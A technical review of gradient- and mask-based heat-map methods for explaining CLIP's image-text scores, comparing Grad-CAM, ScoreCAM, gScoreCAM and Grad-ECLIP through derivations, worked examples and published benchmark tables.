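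For example, a single attention head might give a dog a weight of 0.9 and a patch of sky 0.1, while one of its channels has the value 2 on both. If the gradient at each position equals its attention weight, the dog contributes 1.8 to the score through this channel and the sky contributes 0.2. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to get 0.5 and multiplies both activations by it. The dog and the sky each get a value of 1, so the map doesn't show that the head gave more weight to the dog.

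LayerCAM, a related method, avoids this loss by multiplying each activation by the gradient at its own position. In Chen and colleagues' tests with RN50x16, its box score was about five points higher than Grad-CAM's on ImageNet-v2 but about two points lower on COCO, whose photographs usually show several objects. LayerCAM also discards negative gradients, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. But ScoreCAM, like Grad-CAM, gives each channel a single weight for the whole grid, and it locates objects much better than both other methods. The larger problem for CLIP's ResNets therefore seems to be which channels get the most weight when the weights come from gradients.

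One reason may be that a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Gong and colleagues added random noise to images and compared CLIP's Grad-CAM maps before and after. The structural similarity of the maps (100% for identical maps) was 91.2% when the noise had a standard deviation of 1/255 of the brightness range. It fell to 70.6% at 9/255, a noise level they describe as imperceptible. If such small changes to an image alter the map this much, the gradient at one exact image is a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole channel. ScoreCAM instead masks the image and measures the score after this larger change.

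### Patch tokens that mix information

In a ViT, the patch tokens affect the score only through the last attention layer. Zhao and colleagues found that the attention weights in this layer are extremely sparse, so the score may depend directly on only a few patches. But Grad-CAM applies the same channel weights to every patch, so a patch that gets almost no attention from the class token can still stand out on the map if its values are large.

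A patch's values may also come from elsewhere in the image, since attention in ViT-B/16 has by then passed information between all the tokens eleven times. A high value at a patch of sky may reflect the dog below it, so it doesn't prove that the sky raised the score. Gong and colleagues also cite earlier findings by other researchers that ViTs often produce tokens with unusually large values in background areas that contain little information. These tokens can dominate a weighted sum of activations.

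In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the mixing by taking the patch whose final token best matched the text and computing how much of its attention in the last layer fell on the named object. The share was usually low. It rose when they compared value vectors with each other, which links patches with similar content, instead of comparing queries with keys. One weakness of the test is that the best-matching patch in CLIP often lies in the background, and a background patch can be expected to attend to other background patches.

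Mixing between patch tokens may explain the stray points that Zhao and colleagues saw in Grad-CAM maps of ViTs, but it can't explain the results for RN50x16, which has no patch tokens. Zhao and colleagues also found noisy backgrounds in Grad-CAM maps of a smaller CLIP ResNet, although those maps did mark the right objects.

### Maps that mark the background

CLIP's maps can even be reversed, with higher values on the background than on the object. *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared the final feature vector at each image position directly with the text embedding. It scaled the resulting similarity maps to a fixed range and subtracted the background average from the object average. For two ResNets and three ViTs, the difference was −19 to −24% of the range, averaged over three datasets.

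In the ViTs, the final patch tokens don't affect the CLIP score and OpenAI never trained them to match a text, so this result does not show that the score depends on the background. Li and colleagues measured Grad-CAM in the same way and found an average difference of −12.3% for ViT-B/16 and −9.8% for ViT-B/32, so it also favoured the background, though less strongly. A method that combines gradients with attention maps had positive differences of 6.5% and 16.2%, so the reversal doesn't affect every method that uses gradients.

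The cause is still unclear. In 2022, Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's image encoder with one whose attention maps were much better, but the similarity maps stayed reversed. They blamed the pooling, because the reversal disappeared when they trained new projection layers with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each channel. In their 2023 paper, they instead blamed the self-attention layers for linking unrelated regions. They also found that similarity maps for real labels resembled the map for an empty text, and concluded that much of the noise comes from features that all texts share. This fits the gains that Lin and colleagues got from the softmax target, which subtracts the maps of other texts.

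### Is the model or the method at fault?

Gong and colleagues kept Grad-CAM as it was and changed CLIP. Their method, adversarial fine-tuning, trains the image encoder to resist small changes to the image that are chosen to do as much damage as possible:

1. For each training image, the program stores the embedding from the original encoder.
2. It searches in ten steps for a small change to the pixels that moves the new encoder's embedding as far as possible from the stored one. In the main experiments, no pixel value may change by more than 4/255 of the brightness range.
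3. It adjusts the encoder to bring the embedding of the changed image back towards the stored one.

The program also adds faint random noise to the images. The training uses no texts, because if an image's embedding stays close to the original, so do its scores with all texts. The training relates to heat maps through the gradient with respect to the pixels, which determines which small change has the largest effect. Gong and colleagues showed that their training approximately adds a penalty on these gradients that favours large gradients at a few pixels over small ones everywhere. They trained for two epochs on ImageNet, which took about 34 hours on two graphics cards for ViT-B/16.

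They then tested the maps on 12,419 ImageNet images with outlined objects. In the table, "pointing" is the share of images in which the map's highest point lies on the object, and "energy" is the share of the map's total value that lies on the object. "Simple gradient" is a map of the gradient at each pixel.

| Map (ViT-B/16) | Pointing before (%) | Pointing after (%) | Energy before (%) | Energy after (%) |
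|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 25.77 | 71.15 | 31.32 | 53.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 51.00 | 73.98 | 43.71 | 63.76 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 86.61 | 87.40 | 60.54 | 62.77 |
| Grad-CAM, trained classifier as target | 33.29 | 33.59 | 36.28 | 37.02 |

Fine-tuning raised Grad-CAM's pointing accuracy by 23 percentage points without changing the method's formula, so part of Grad-CAM's weakness comes from the model. Most of this gain doesn't depend on the particular penalty, since an earlier form of adversarial fine-tuning, designed only for robustness, reached 70.1% in a separate comparison, against 74.3% for the new form. The maps also became more stable, and their similarity under the strongest noise rose from 70.6% to 98.6%.

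The method seems to matter more, however. Grad-ECLIP located objects better in the original CLIP than Grad-CAM did in the fine-tuned one, and fine-tuning raised Grad-ECLIP's pointing score by less than one point. In the last row of the table, Gong and colleagues replaced the CLIP score with the output of a linear classifier trained on the image embeddings. Grad-CAM hardly improved, which is further evidence that a better encoder isn't enough. How poorly Grad-CAM performs is also uncertain. With the same type of encoder and dataset, Zhao and colleagues measured a pointing score of only 18.5% for Grad-CAM. The difference between the two groups' scores is larger than the whole gain from fine-tuning, so implementation details must have a large effect.

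Maps of the fine-tuned encoder also describe a different model from the original CLIP. Gong and colleagues believe that the original relies on patterns obscure to people, and that fine-tuning makes it use more recognizable ones. If so, some of the untidiness in the original maps may correctly reflect what the original score depends on, and the cleaner maps can't explain that score.

The change also lowers accuracy, which Gong and colleagues measured on a larger encoder, ViT-L/14. With the limit of 4/255, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 70.9% on ImageNet and from 73.0% to 61.0% on average across 13 other datasets. With a limit of 1/255, ImageNet accuracy rose to 75.9% and the average on the other datasets fell only to 70.1%. Most of this drop came from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where accuracy fell from 62.7% to 31.6%. Gong and colleagues show that simple gradient maps already look much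 cleaner at 1/255, but they give no localization scores for Grad-CAM at that setting.

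## How does gScoreCAM choose its channels, and what does the choice save?

gScoreCAM chooses channels by their gradients but does not use the gradients as weights. It masks the image with each chosen activation map, and the CLIP score of the masked image determines the channel's weight. The masking comes from ScoreCAM, an earlier method that treats every channel of the layer this way and therefore needs thousands of passes through the network for one heat map.

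### ScoreCAM

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed Score-CAM for image classifiers because they doubted that gradients measure a channel's importance. In one of their examples, Grad-CAM gave three channels the weights 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. When they showed the network only the part of the image that each channel marked, the part marked by the channel with the highest weight raised the class score the least.

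ScoreCAM replaces the gradients with this kind of test:

1. The network processes the image once, and the program stores the activation maps $A^k$ of a chosen layer.
2. The program enlarges each activation map to the size of the image.
3. Min-max scaling brings the values of each enlarged map into the range from 0 to 1, which turns it into a mask $H^k$.
4. The program multiplies the image $X$ by each mask, pixel by pixel.
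5. The network processes every masked image. From each resulting score, the program subtracts the score of a baseline image $X_b$, such as one whose values are all zero.
6. A softmax over the channels turns these differences into channel weights that add up to 1.
7. The program multiplies the original activation maps by the weights, adds them up and applies ReLU.

In symbols, steps 5 and 6 are

$$s_k = S(X\circ H^k) - S(X_b), \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

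where $\circ$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. In the earlier example with the dog, the cat and the grass, the fur channel had the values 4 and 0 in the top row and 2 and 0 in the bottom row. Its mask has the values 1, 0, 0.5 and 0, so the dog stays visible and the cat disappears. The masked image should still match "dog" well, which gives the fur channel a high weight. The mask of the cat-ear channel hides the dog, so that channel should get a low one.

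ScoreCAM thus measures whether the marked part of the image is enough for a high score. Ablation-CAM, as described in *Cluster-CAM* (2023), instead sets one activation map to zero inside the network and weights the channel by how far the score falls. The two methods can disagree when a photograph shows two dogs and each activates a different channel. Removing one channel may hardly lower the score, because the other dog remains. With ScoreCAM, each dog alone can produce a high score, so both channels get high weights. Wang and colleagues did find that ScoreCAM marked several objects of the same class where Grad-CAM tended to mark only one.

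### Where the published descriptions differ

Chen and colleagues omit the mask scaling, the baseline image and the final ReLU from their summary of ScoreCAM. Leaving out the baseline changes nothing, because subtracting the same number $b$ from every score multiplies every term of the softmax by $e^{-b}$, which cancels. Leaving out the ReLU also changes nothing in CLIP's ResNets, because the activations there are never negative and the softmax weights are always positive.

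Scaling the masks matters because, without it, a channel whose values reach 5 would multiply some pixels by 5, and a channel that never exceeds 0.1 would hide almost the whole image. The score would then depend on how strong the channel is as well as on where it is active. Chen and colleagues probably scaled the masks, because they built on PyTorchCAM, a public library whose ScoreCAM code includes this step. The copy of that code in Hugging Face's *score cam* scales each mask to the range from 0 to 1 and computes no baseline score.

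Scaling also gives a faint channel a mask as strong as any other. This does little harm to the heat map, because the program adds up the original activation maps, in which the channel is still faint. Scaling a channel that is zero everywhere means dividing zero by zero, and the copied code doesn't handle this case.

### gScoreCAM's algorithm

Chen and colleagues add a selection step before the masking:

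1. CLIP processes the image and the text once, and the program stores the $N$ activation maps of the chosen layer.
2. One backward pass gives the gradient of the score for each channel at each position.
3. The program averages each channel's gradients and keeps the $k$ channels with the largest averages. The standard setting is $k = 300$.
4. It masks the image with each of these $k$ activation maps, and CLIP scores the $k$ masked images against the text.
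5. A softmax turns the $k$ scores into weights. The program adds up the $k$ weighted activation maps and discards all other channels.

The average in step 3 must run over the width and height of the layer's grid, as Chen and colleagues describe it elsewhere in the paper. In one passage they describe it as running over the image's three colour channels, but the layer has 3,072 channels, none of which is a colour channel.

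gScoreCAM selects channels by their average gradient, which is Grad-CAM's channel weight. It therefore keeps the 300 channels that Grad-CAM weights most heavily and gives them new weights. Grad-CAM's positive weights locate objects hardly better than equal weights, but the selection only has to include enough useful channels, because masking can then sort them from the rest.

A channel with a large gradient would raise the score if it became more active, but it may be inactive in the given image. It then takes up one of the 300 places and adds nothing to the map. Ranking channels by the gradient multiplied by the activation would avoid this, but Chen and colleagues compared only rankings that use the gradient alone.

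Nearly half of Grad-CAM's weights in RN50x16 are negative, so the 300 channels gScoreCAM chooses normally all come from the positive half. The softmax then makes every weight positive, so gScoreCAM can only leave out an unwanted channel or give it a small weight, whereas Grad-CAM can subtract it.

### Passes, seconds and memory

Chen and colleagues timed the methods on RN50x16 with one Nvidia 1080Ti graphics card and averaged the times over 200 image-text pairs. The table includes GroupCAM, which uses one mask for a whole group of channels, and RISE, which uses random masks. The last column is the time divided by the number of forward passes.

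| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Seconds per pair | Milliseconds per forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 210 |
| GroupCAM | 96 | 1 | 1.99 | 21 |
| gScoreCAM | 301 | 1 | 7.40 | 25 |
| ScoreCAM | 3,073 | 0 | 55.75 | 18 |
| RISE | 8,001 | 0 | 166.57 | 21 |

gScoreCAM needs about a tenth of ScoreCAM's forward passes but runs only 7.5 times as fast, which Chen and colleagues round to eight. A smaller saving in time is what one would expect if part of the work is the same for both methods. If the time consists of a fixed part and an equal amount for each pass, the two measurements imply 17 milliseconds per pass and a fixed part of about 2.2 seconds.

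The fixed 2.2 seconds may come from the way gScoreCAM's code prepares its masks or moves data between the processor and the graphics card. The extra backward pass is too fast to account for them, since Grad-CAM completes a forward and a backward pass in 0.21 seconds. The fixed time also can't be common to all the methods, because GroupCAM finishes in less than 2.2 seconds. Chen and colleagues describe the times as approximate and give no breakdown.

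At these speeds, processing the 10,000 images of ImageNet-v2 takes six and a half days with ScoreCAM, 21 hours with gScoreCAM and 35 minutes with Grad-CAM. Chen and colleagues say a major limitation of gScoreCAM is that it is still slower than methods that need only one pass.

The selection can also save memory. The ScoreCAM code on Hugging Face creates all the masked images before it scores any of them. *Appendix for gScoreCAM* lists the input size of RN50x16 as 384 by 384 pixels. At four bytes per value, 3,072 masked copies in three colours take up 5.4 gigabytes, and 300 copies take up 0.5 gigabytes. A program could avoid using 5.4 gigabytes by creating the copies in small batches.

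Developers have used gScoreCAM with other models from the CLIP family. *MedCLIP-SAM for Universal Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) presents a system that makes gScoreCAM maps from BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, for texts such as "benign breast tumour". The system turns each map into a box and passes it to SAM, which outlines the object inside the box. Replicate's online demo, *gscorecam-clip-analyzer*, uses 300 channels by default and lets the user choose any number from 1 to 3,072. Replicate says a request typically takes up to 24 seconds on an Nvidia T4 card.

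### How many channels, and which ones?

Chen and colleagues chose $k$ by drawing boxes from the heat maps and comparing them with boxes drawn by people. On COCO, a box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. On ImageNet-v2, the figure is averaged over thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All figures are for RN50x16.

| Channels | ImageNet-v2 (%) | COCO (%) |
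|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 49.83 | 15.72 |
| Top 100 | 54.97 | 19.25 |
| Top 200 | 53.75 | 20.50 |
| Top 300 | 56.61 | 20.83 |
| Top 400 | 56.60 | 20.89 |
| Top 500 | 57.38 | 20.89 |
| Top 600 | 56.55 | 20.89 |
| 300 at random | 55.12 | 18.55 |
| All 3,072 (ScoreCAM) | 57.78 | 20.43 |

Accuracy on COCO hardly changes beyond 300 channels. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy peaks overall at 500 channels, but they chose 300, which takes 60% as long. They made this choice using the same two datasets on which they then compared gScoreCAM with other methods, which could slightly favour gScoreCAM. The risk seems small, because results are similar from 300 to 600 channels and the same setting worked on the smaller RN50x4 without further adjustment.

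The top 20 channels do worse than 300 random ones on both datasets, so the gradient ranking isn't precise enough to pick out a few good channels.

Chen and colleagues also compared three ways of reducing a channel's gradients to one number. One, "max-abs", takes the largest absolute value on the grid, and another, "average-abs", averages the absolute values.

| Ranking of the top 300 | ImageNet-v2 (%) | COCO (%) |
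|---|---|---|
| Average-abs | 54.57 | 20.35 |
| Max-abs | 56.46 | 20.62 |
| Average gradient | 56.61 | 20.83 |

Ranking channels by the absolute value of their gradients can select some that lower the score over others that raise it, because a large negative gradient counts as much as a large positive one. The losses are small, at most two points, perhaps because CLIP gives these channels' masked images low scores.

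### How much does each step contribute?

Grad-CAM scores 38.90% on ImageNet-v2 and 11.59% on COCO. Replacing its weights with mask scores on 300 random channels adds 16.2 points on ImageNet-v2 and 7.0 on COCO. Choosing the 300 channels by gradient instead of at random adds another 1.5 points on ImageNet-v2 and 2.3 on COCO. By this count, the gradient selection accounts for 8% of the total gain on ImageNet-v2 and 25% on COCO, and the rest comes from the change of weights.

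The gain from gScoreCAM's choice of channels on ImageNet-v2 may be due to chance. Results there fluctuate by about a point as $k$ increases, and Chen and colleagues give no margin of error for the random choice. The COCO results rise smoothly, which makes the 2.3-point gain there more credible. COCO photographs also contain more objects that could be mistaken for the target, so excluding channels that respond to the wrong object should help more.

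Compared with scoring every channel, as ScoreCAM does, selecting channels loses 1.2 points on ImageNet-v2 and gains 0.4 on COCO, so its main benefit is saving time.

The larger gain comes from the new weights and has two possible explanations. The mask scores may identify the channels that respond to the named object, or it may be enough that all the weights are positive, since Grad-CAM's negative weights push much of the map below zero. Even a map that ignores the text could do fairly well on ImageNet-v2, where a fixed blob in the middle scores 52.5%. Chen and colleagues don't report results for boxes drawn with equal weights, which would separate the two effects. The softmax determines how much the mask scores can matter.

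### Raw cosines or multiplied scores in the softmax

Wang and colleagues designed the softmax for classifier scores, which have no fixed range and can easily differ by several units. In one of their tests, on a picture of a dog and a cat, the map for "tiger cat" marked both animals without the softmax but only the cat with it.

CLIP scores, by contrast, are cosines and usually lie close together. If two masked images score 0.15 and 0.25, the softmax gives the second image's channel $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1, times the weight of the first. If the program first multiplies the scores by 100, the limit that CLIP's learned scaling factor reached in training, the second channel gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight of the first.

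This can change the map considerably. In the example with the dog, the cat and the grass, suppose the text is "dog" and the masked images score 0.25 for the fur channel, 0.15 for the cat-ear channel and 0.20 for the grass channel. The raw cosines give these channels weights of 0.35, 0.32 and 0.33, while the multiplied scores give them weights of 0.993, 0.00005 and 0.007.

| Position | Equal weights | Softmax of raw cosines | Softmax of scores multiplied by 100 |
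|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (dog) | 1.33 | 1.40 | 3.97 |
| Top right (cat) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Bottom left (dog and grass) | 1.33 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| Bottom right (cat and grass) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

With raw cosines as weights, the map is almost the plain average of the channels. ScoreCAM's map would therefore hardly change with the text, and gScoreCAM's would change mainly because the text affects which channels it chooses.

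Chen and colleagues don't say which version they used. The library code doesn't show this either, because it applies the softmax to whatever number the model returns. OpenAI's code returns cosines multiplied by 100 when a program runs the complete model, but a program can also compute the unscaled cosine from the two embeddings.

The measured weight quality does, however, give a lower bound on $R$, the difference between the highest and lowest scores that enter the softmax. No channel's weight can exceed $e^R/N$, which is $e^R$ times its equal share. The weight quality is a weighted sum of the channels' overlaps with the object, so it can't exceed $e^R$ times its value for equal weights. ScoreCAM reached 0.0881 and equal weights 0.0380, a ratio of 2.32, so $R$ must be at least $\ln 2.32 \approx 0.84$.

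Raw cosines from one image and one text would hardly differ by that much. With a more realistic difference of 0.2, the weight quality could not exceed 0.046. If the scores were multiplied by 100, a difference of only 0.0084 between the cosines would be enough. ScoreCAM's result therefore doesn't fit near-equal weights, and Chen and colleagues very probably applied the softmax to multiplied scores. This assumes that they measured weight quality with the same weights they used for the heat maps.

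Multiplying the scores by 100 would also explain why random channels do so well, because the softmax would then concentrate the weight on a few channels. If the cosines of the masked images followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, the weights would be as concentrated as if 37% of the channels shared the weight equally. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the figure would be about 2%. Among 300 random channels, a few probably mark the object well, and the softmax would give those most of the weight, leaving little for the gradient selection to improve.

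Anyone who reimplements gScoreCAM has to make this choice deliberately, because a program that uses raw cosines will still produce a plausible heat map. A softmax in the wrong place can have an even stronger effect. amirro1 (2024), a user of a different library, reported in *scorecam seems to be weighting all feature maps equally* that its ScoreCAM gave every channel a weight of 1, and traced this to a line that applies a softmax to the model's output for each masked image. CLIP with a single text produces only one output per image, and the softmax of a single number is always 1.

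### What CLIP receives when the image is masked

The masked images look unlike ordinary photographs. Image networks usually subtract an average colour from each pixel before the first layer, and the library code applies the masks after this step. Multiplying a pixel by zero therefore gives it the average colour, a brownish grey, rather than black. In RN50x16, each of the 12 by 12 grid positions covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the masks have soft edges and the visible part of the scene fades into grey.

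Few of CLIP's training images can have looked like this, so the score of a masked image may reflect its unusual appearance as well as its visible content. The softmax would cancel this effect if masking lowered every score by the same amount, but masks differ in how much they hide. A broad mask leaves a more natural picture, which could give channels with widespread activity an advantage unrelated to the object. The baseline image in the original method can't correct this because it changes every score equally.

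Context could have a similar effect. A racket on a tennis court may match the text "racket" better than a racket surrounded by grey. In an example from Chen and colleagues, ScoreCAM marked both the racket and the court, and the resulting box missed the racket. The box from gScoreCAM, which used only the top 300 channels, had an intersection over union of 0.649 with the true box. Chen and colleagues also observed that ScoreCAM tends to produce large maps, and that the maps become noisier as the number of channels increases. These observations fit a preference for broad masks, but they didn't test how CLIP's scores respond to masking itself.

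Some evidence from classifiers suggests that masking doesn't make the scores meaningless. Wang and colleagues used heat maps to hide half the pixels in each of 2,000 ImageNet images and measured the probability that VGG16 gave to the class. With ScoreCAM maps, the probability fell by 31.5% on average, compared with 47.8% for Grad-CAM. In 30.6% of the images it rose, so the hidden half had been making the class less likely. But the test favours ScoreCAM, because ScoreCAM also uses masked images to set its weights. And VGG16 chooses from a fixed list of classes, whereas CLIP can also match an image with texts about its style or quality.

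### The version for vision transformers

For ViT-B/32, Chen and colleagues use the same grid of patch tokens as for Grad-CAM and leave the algorithm unchanged. Selecting 300 channels saves less here because they make up 39% of the model's 768 channels, compared with 10% in RN50x16. A map takes 0.84 seconds because the model itself is faster.

Patch tokens can have negative values, which cause problems for masking. If a channel ranges from −2 to 2, scaling turns a value of 0 into 0.5, so places where the channel is inactive stay half visible. If the channel is strongly negative on the dog, its mask hides the dog. Grad-CAM could give such a channel a negative weight and still highlight the dog, but gScoreCAM's weights are always positive. The channel therefore lowers the map at the dog's position, and the final ReLU, which has no effect in the ResNets, can then remove the dog from the map.

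*Appendix for gScoreCAM* reports COCO scores of 10.10% for gScoreCAM and 10.21% for ScoreCAM with ViT-B/32, about half of what either method achieves with RN50x16. The main paper gives 12.73% for gScoreCAM in what appears to be the same test, and Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference. Selecting channels by gradient adds two and a half points to this model's accuracy if the higher figure is correct, but makes no real difference if the lower one is.

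Chen and colleagues list poor performance on transformers and the need to choose $k$ as limitations of gScoreCAM. The description of the code on Replicate claims state-of-the-art localization for both the ResNet and the ViT versions of CLIP, but the paper's measurements don't support this for ViT-B/32. On that model, HilaCAM, which builds its maps from attention weights, scored slightly higher than gScoreCAM on all three datasets.

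## How does Grad-ECLIP weight channels and image positions?

Like Grad-CAM, Grad-ECLIP needs only one forward and one backward pass per heat map. Unlike Grad-CAM, it takes the gradient inside the last attention layer instead of at the patch tokens, and it gives each image position its own weight. Zhao and colleagues first published it in *Gradient-based Visual Explanation for Transformer-based CLIP* (2024). Their later, longer paper adds a version for ResNets and more ablations, which are tests that remove or change one part of a method.

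### From the score to the channel weights

In a vision transformer, the patches affect the score through a single vector, the class token's attention output in the last layer:

$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

As before, $v_i$ is the value vector of patch $i$ and $a_i$ is its attention weight. In ViT-B/16, the sum runs over 196 patches and the class token, and $o$ has 768 channels. The rest of the block and a final projection turn $o$ and the class token's existing contents into the image embedding.

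If the score were a weighted sum of the channels of $o$, it would be easy to divide it among the patches, because $o$ is already a sum over patches. The real score isn't linear in $o$, so Zhao and colleagues replace it with the linear function whose slope matches the score's slope as closely as possible. The best match is the gradient:

$$w_c = \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}$$

These 768 numbers are the channel weights. Backpropagation computes them through the actual network, including the nonlinear steps after the attention layer. As in Grad-CAM, the method introduces an approximation only when it multiplies the weights by whole feature vectors.

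For image maps, Zhao and colleagues use only the last attention layer's part of the score. To justify this, they start from the fact that each transformer block adds its output to what the class token already contains, so the final class token is a sum. If the steps after it are roughly linear, the score splits into one part for each attention layer.

Putting the attention output into the linear function gives

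$$\sum_c w_c\,o_c = \sum_i a_i \sum_c w_c\,v_{ic}$$

As in the original CAM, only the order of the sums changes. The inner sum is the gradient-value product, which is high if the patch's value vector points in the direction that raises the score. The attention weight determines how much of that vector reaches the class token.

*Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (Cui and Fan, 2026) proves that a patch's gradient-value product equals the derivative of the score with respect to the patch's attention weight $a_i$. A positive product therefore means that the score would rise if the class token gave that patch slightly more weight, with the other weights unchanged.

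### The complete procedure

Zhao and colleagues replace the attention weight with a different spatial weight, $\lambda_i$, and apply ReLU:

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

A program computes this map in six steps:

1. CLIP processes the image and the text. The program stores the class token's query and the keys and values of all patches in the last attention layer.
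2. Backpropagation from the score to $o$ gives the channel weights.
3. The program multiplies each patch's value vector by the channel weights, entry by entry, and adds up the products.
4. It takes the dot product of the class token's query with each patch's key and scales these similarities so that they run from 0 to 1. The results are the spatial weights.
5. It multiplies each patch's sum from step 3 by its spatial weight and sets negative results to zero.
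6. It arranges the 196 results in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

A spatial weight lies between 0 and 1, so it can weaken a position or remove it from the map, but it can't make a negative sum positive.

The text affects only step 2. The queries, keys and values all come from the image encoder, so an image has the same spatial weights for every text. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the map for "holding" marks a person's hands, while the map for "standing" marks the legs and some sticks in the snow. This difference comes entirely from the channel weights.

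The channel weights also determine how the map for a phrase relates to the maps for its words, because the weights depend linearly on the gradient of the score with respect to the image embedding. If CLIP's embedding for "young horse" pointed in the same direction as the sum of its embeddings for "young" and "horse", the phrase map would be proportional to the sum of the two word maps, before ReLU. Zhao and colleagues tested how closely phrase maps match combined word maps on 60 COCO images. For phrases that matched the image, the cosine similarity between the phrase map and the sum of the word maps was 0.975 for an adjective with a noun and 0.981 for a verb with a noun. When the word maps were multiplied, the similarities were 0.787 and 0.723. They infer that CLIP largely matches a phrase word by word.

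### Why the spatial weight is not the attention weight

The derivation gives the softmax attention weight $a_i$ as the spatial weight. Zhao and colleagues tried this and found that the maps looked the same as maps of the attention weights alone. They attribute this to the sparse attention in CLIP's last layer.

If one patch gets 50 times as much attention as another, its value on the map will be higher unless the other patch's gradient-value product is more than 50 times as large. Attention then determines which patches stand out, and since it doesn't depend on the text, maps for different texts differ little except where the product changes sign. Raw attention also locates the object poorly. Its highest point fell on the object in only 12.2% of the ImageNet images that Zhao and colleagues tested.

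They therefore leave out the softmax and scale the similarities directly:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{q\cdot k_i - \min_j q\cdot k_j}{\max_j q\cdot k_j - \min_j q\cdot k_j}$$

where $q$ is the class token's query and $k_i$ is the key of patch $i$. They describe the result as a "loosened" attention map. It keeps the order of the attention weights but replaces the exponential differences between them with proportional ones.

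The scaling always gives the least similar patch a weight of 0 and the most similar a weight of 1, even if all the similarities are close together. If three patches have attention logits (the numbers that enter the softmax) of 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, their softmax weights are nearly equal, at 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37. Their loosened weights are 0, 0.5 and 1, which are much further apart. The loosened weights are looser than the softmax weights only where the logits are far apart, as Zhao and colleagues found them to be in CLIP.

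### An example with three patches

Suppose the attention layer has two channels with the weights 2 and −1. Three patches have the value vectors (3, 1), (1.5, 1) and (0, 2). The gradient-value product of the first patch is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and those of the others are 2 and −2. Their attention logits are 6, 10 and 0. Leaving out the class token's attention to itself, the two kinds of spatial weight give these maps:

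| Patch | Gradient-value product | Attention logit | Softmax weight | Map with softmax | Loosened weight | Map with loosened weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.018 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 0.982 | 1.96 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the softmax, almost all of the map's total value is at patch 2. With the loosened weights, the peak moves to patch 1, whose content fits the text better, although less than 2% of the class token's attention output comes from that patch. Patch 3 is zero in both maps because its product is negative. The loosened weights would have made it zero even if its product were large and positive, because it has the lowest similarity.

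Before ReLU, the softmax map's values sum exactly to the linear function $\sum_c w_c o_c$, which is about 2.05 for this image. The loosened map's values sum to 5, so they no longer divide that value among the patches. A position's value on a Grad-ECLIP map is therefore an index of importance, and the difference between 3 and 2 doesn't correspond to a difference in contribution to the score.

### Queries and keys of unit length

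The formula uses the query and keys without scaling them, but Cui and Fan report that Grad-ECLIP's computation scales the query and every key to length 1 before comparing them, which makes the similarity a cosine.

Scaling the query changes nothing, because it multiplies all similarities by the same factor, and so the later scaling from 0 to 1 cancels it. Scaling the keys does matter, because a long key gives a patch a high dot product even if its direction matches the query less well. Cui and Fan illustrate this with the query (1, 0) and the keys (0.8, 0.6) and (1.414, 1.414). The dot products are 0.8 and 1.414, so the second patch gets more attention. The second key has length 2, and after scaling, the similarities are 0.8 and 0.707. The first patch now ranks higher and gets the spatial weight 1, while the second gets 0. (Cui and Fan print 8.60 for the first weight, which can't be right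 for a number between 0 and 1.)

With this step, the spatial weights may be ordered differently from the attention weights. If the keys in the three-patch example had lengths 1, 2 and 1, the similarities would be in the ratio 6:5:0, and the map would be 5, 1.67 and 0 instead of 3, 2 and 0. A program that follows only the published formula can therefore produce different maps from one that includes the step Cui and Fan describe.

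### How the channel weights differ from Grad-CAM's

For a vision transformer, the two methods differ in four ways:

| | Grad-CAM | Grad-ECLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Where the gradient is taken | Patch tokens from the second-to-last block | Class token's attention output in the last block |
| What is averaged | Each channel's gradients over all patches | Nothing, because the output is one vector |
| Features in the sum | Patch tokens | Value vectors |
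| Weight for each position | None | Query-key similarity, scaled from 0 to 1 |

A short calculation shows that Grad-CAM and Grad-ECLIP are more similar than they appear in the table, although Zhao and colleagues conclude from Grad-CAM's poor maps that a ViT's patch tokens are unsuitable for class activation maps.

Let $x_i$ be patch token $i$ after the normalization step at the start of the last block, and let $W_V$ be the matrix that turns a token into its value vector. With fixed attention weights, a small change $\delta$ in $x_i$ changes the attention output by $a_i W_V\delta$, so the gradient at this token is $a_i W_V^{\mathsf T} w$. Grad-CAM averages this over the $Z$ patches. The attention weights of the patches add up to $1 - a_{\mathrm{cls}}$, where $a_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the attention the class token gives to itself, so the average is

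$$\frac{1-a_{\mathrm{cls}}}{Z}\,W_V^{\mathsf T} w$$

Multiplying it by the token gives Grad-CAM's value for patch $i$:

$$\frac{1-a_{\mathrm{cls}}}{Z}\;w\cdot(W_V x_i)$$

The vector $W_V x_i$ is the value vector $v_i$ without the constant vector that the layer adds to every value. Grad-CAM's value equals the gradient-value product up to that constant and a common factor.

The tokens also affect the score through their keys, but averaging removes most of this effect. An average gradient describes what happens when all the patch tokens shift by the same vector. Such a shift changes the similarities of all patches by the same amount, and a softmax's output stays the same when all its inputs change equally. Some of the effect remains only because the class token, which also has a key, doesn't shift with the patches.

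Grad-CAM applied to the normalized tokens should therefore give nearly the same map as Grad-ECLIP without its spatial weight, if both use the same number of attention heads. But Zhao and colleagues measured a pointing accuracy of 18.5% for Grad-CAM and 83.6% for Grad-ECLIP without the spatial weight.

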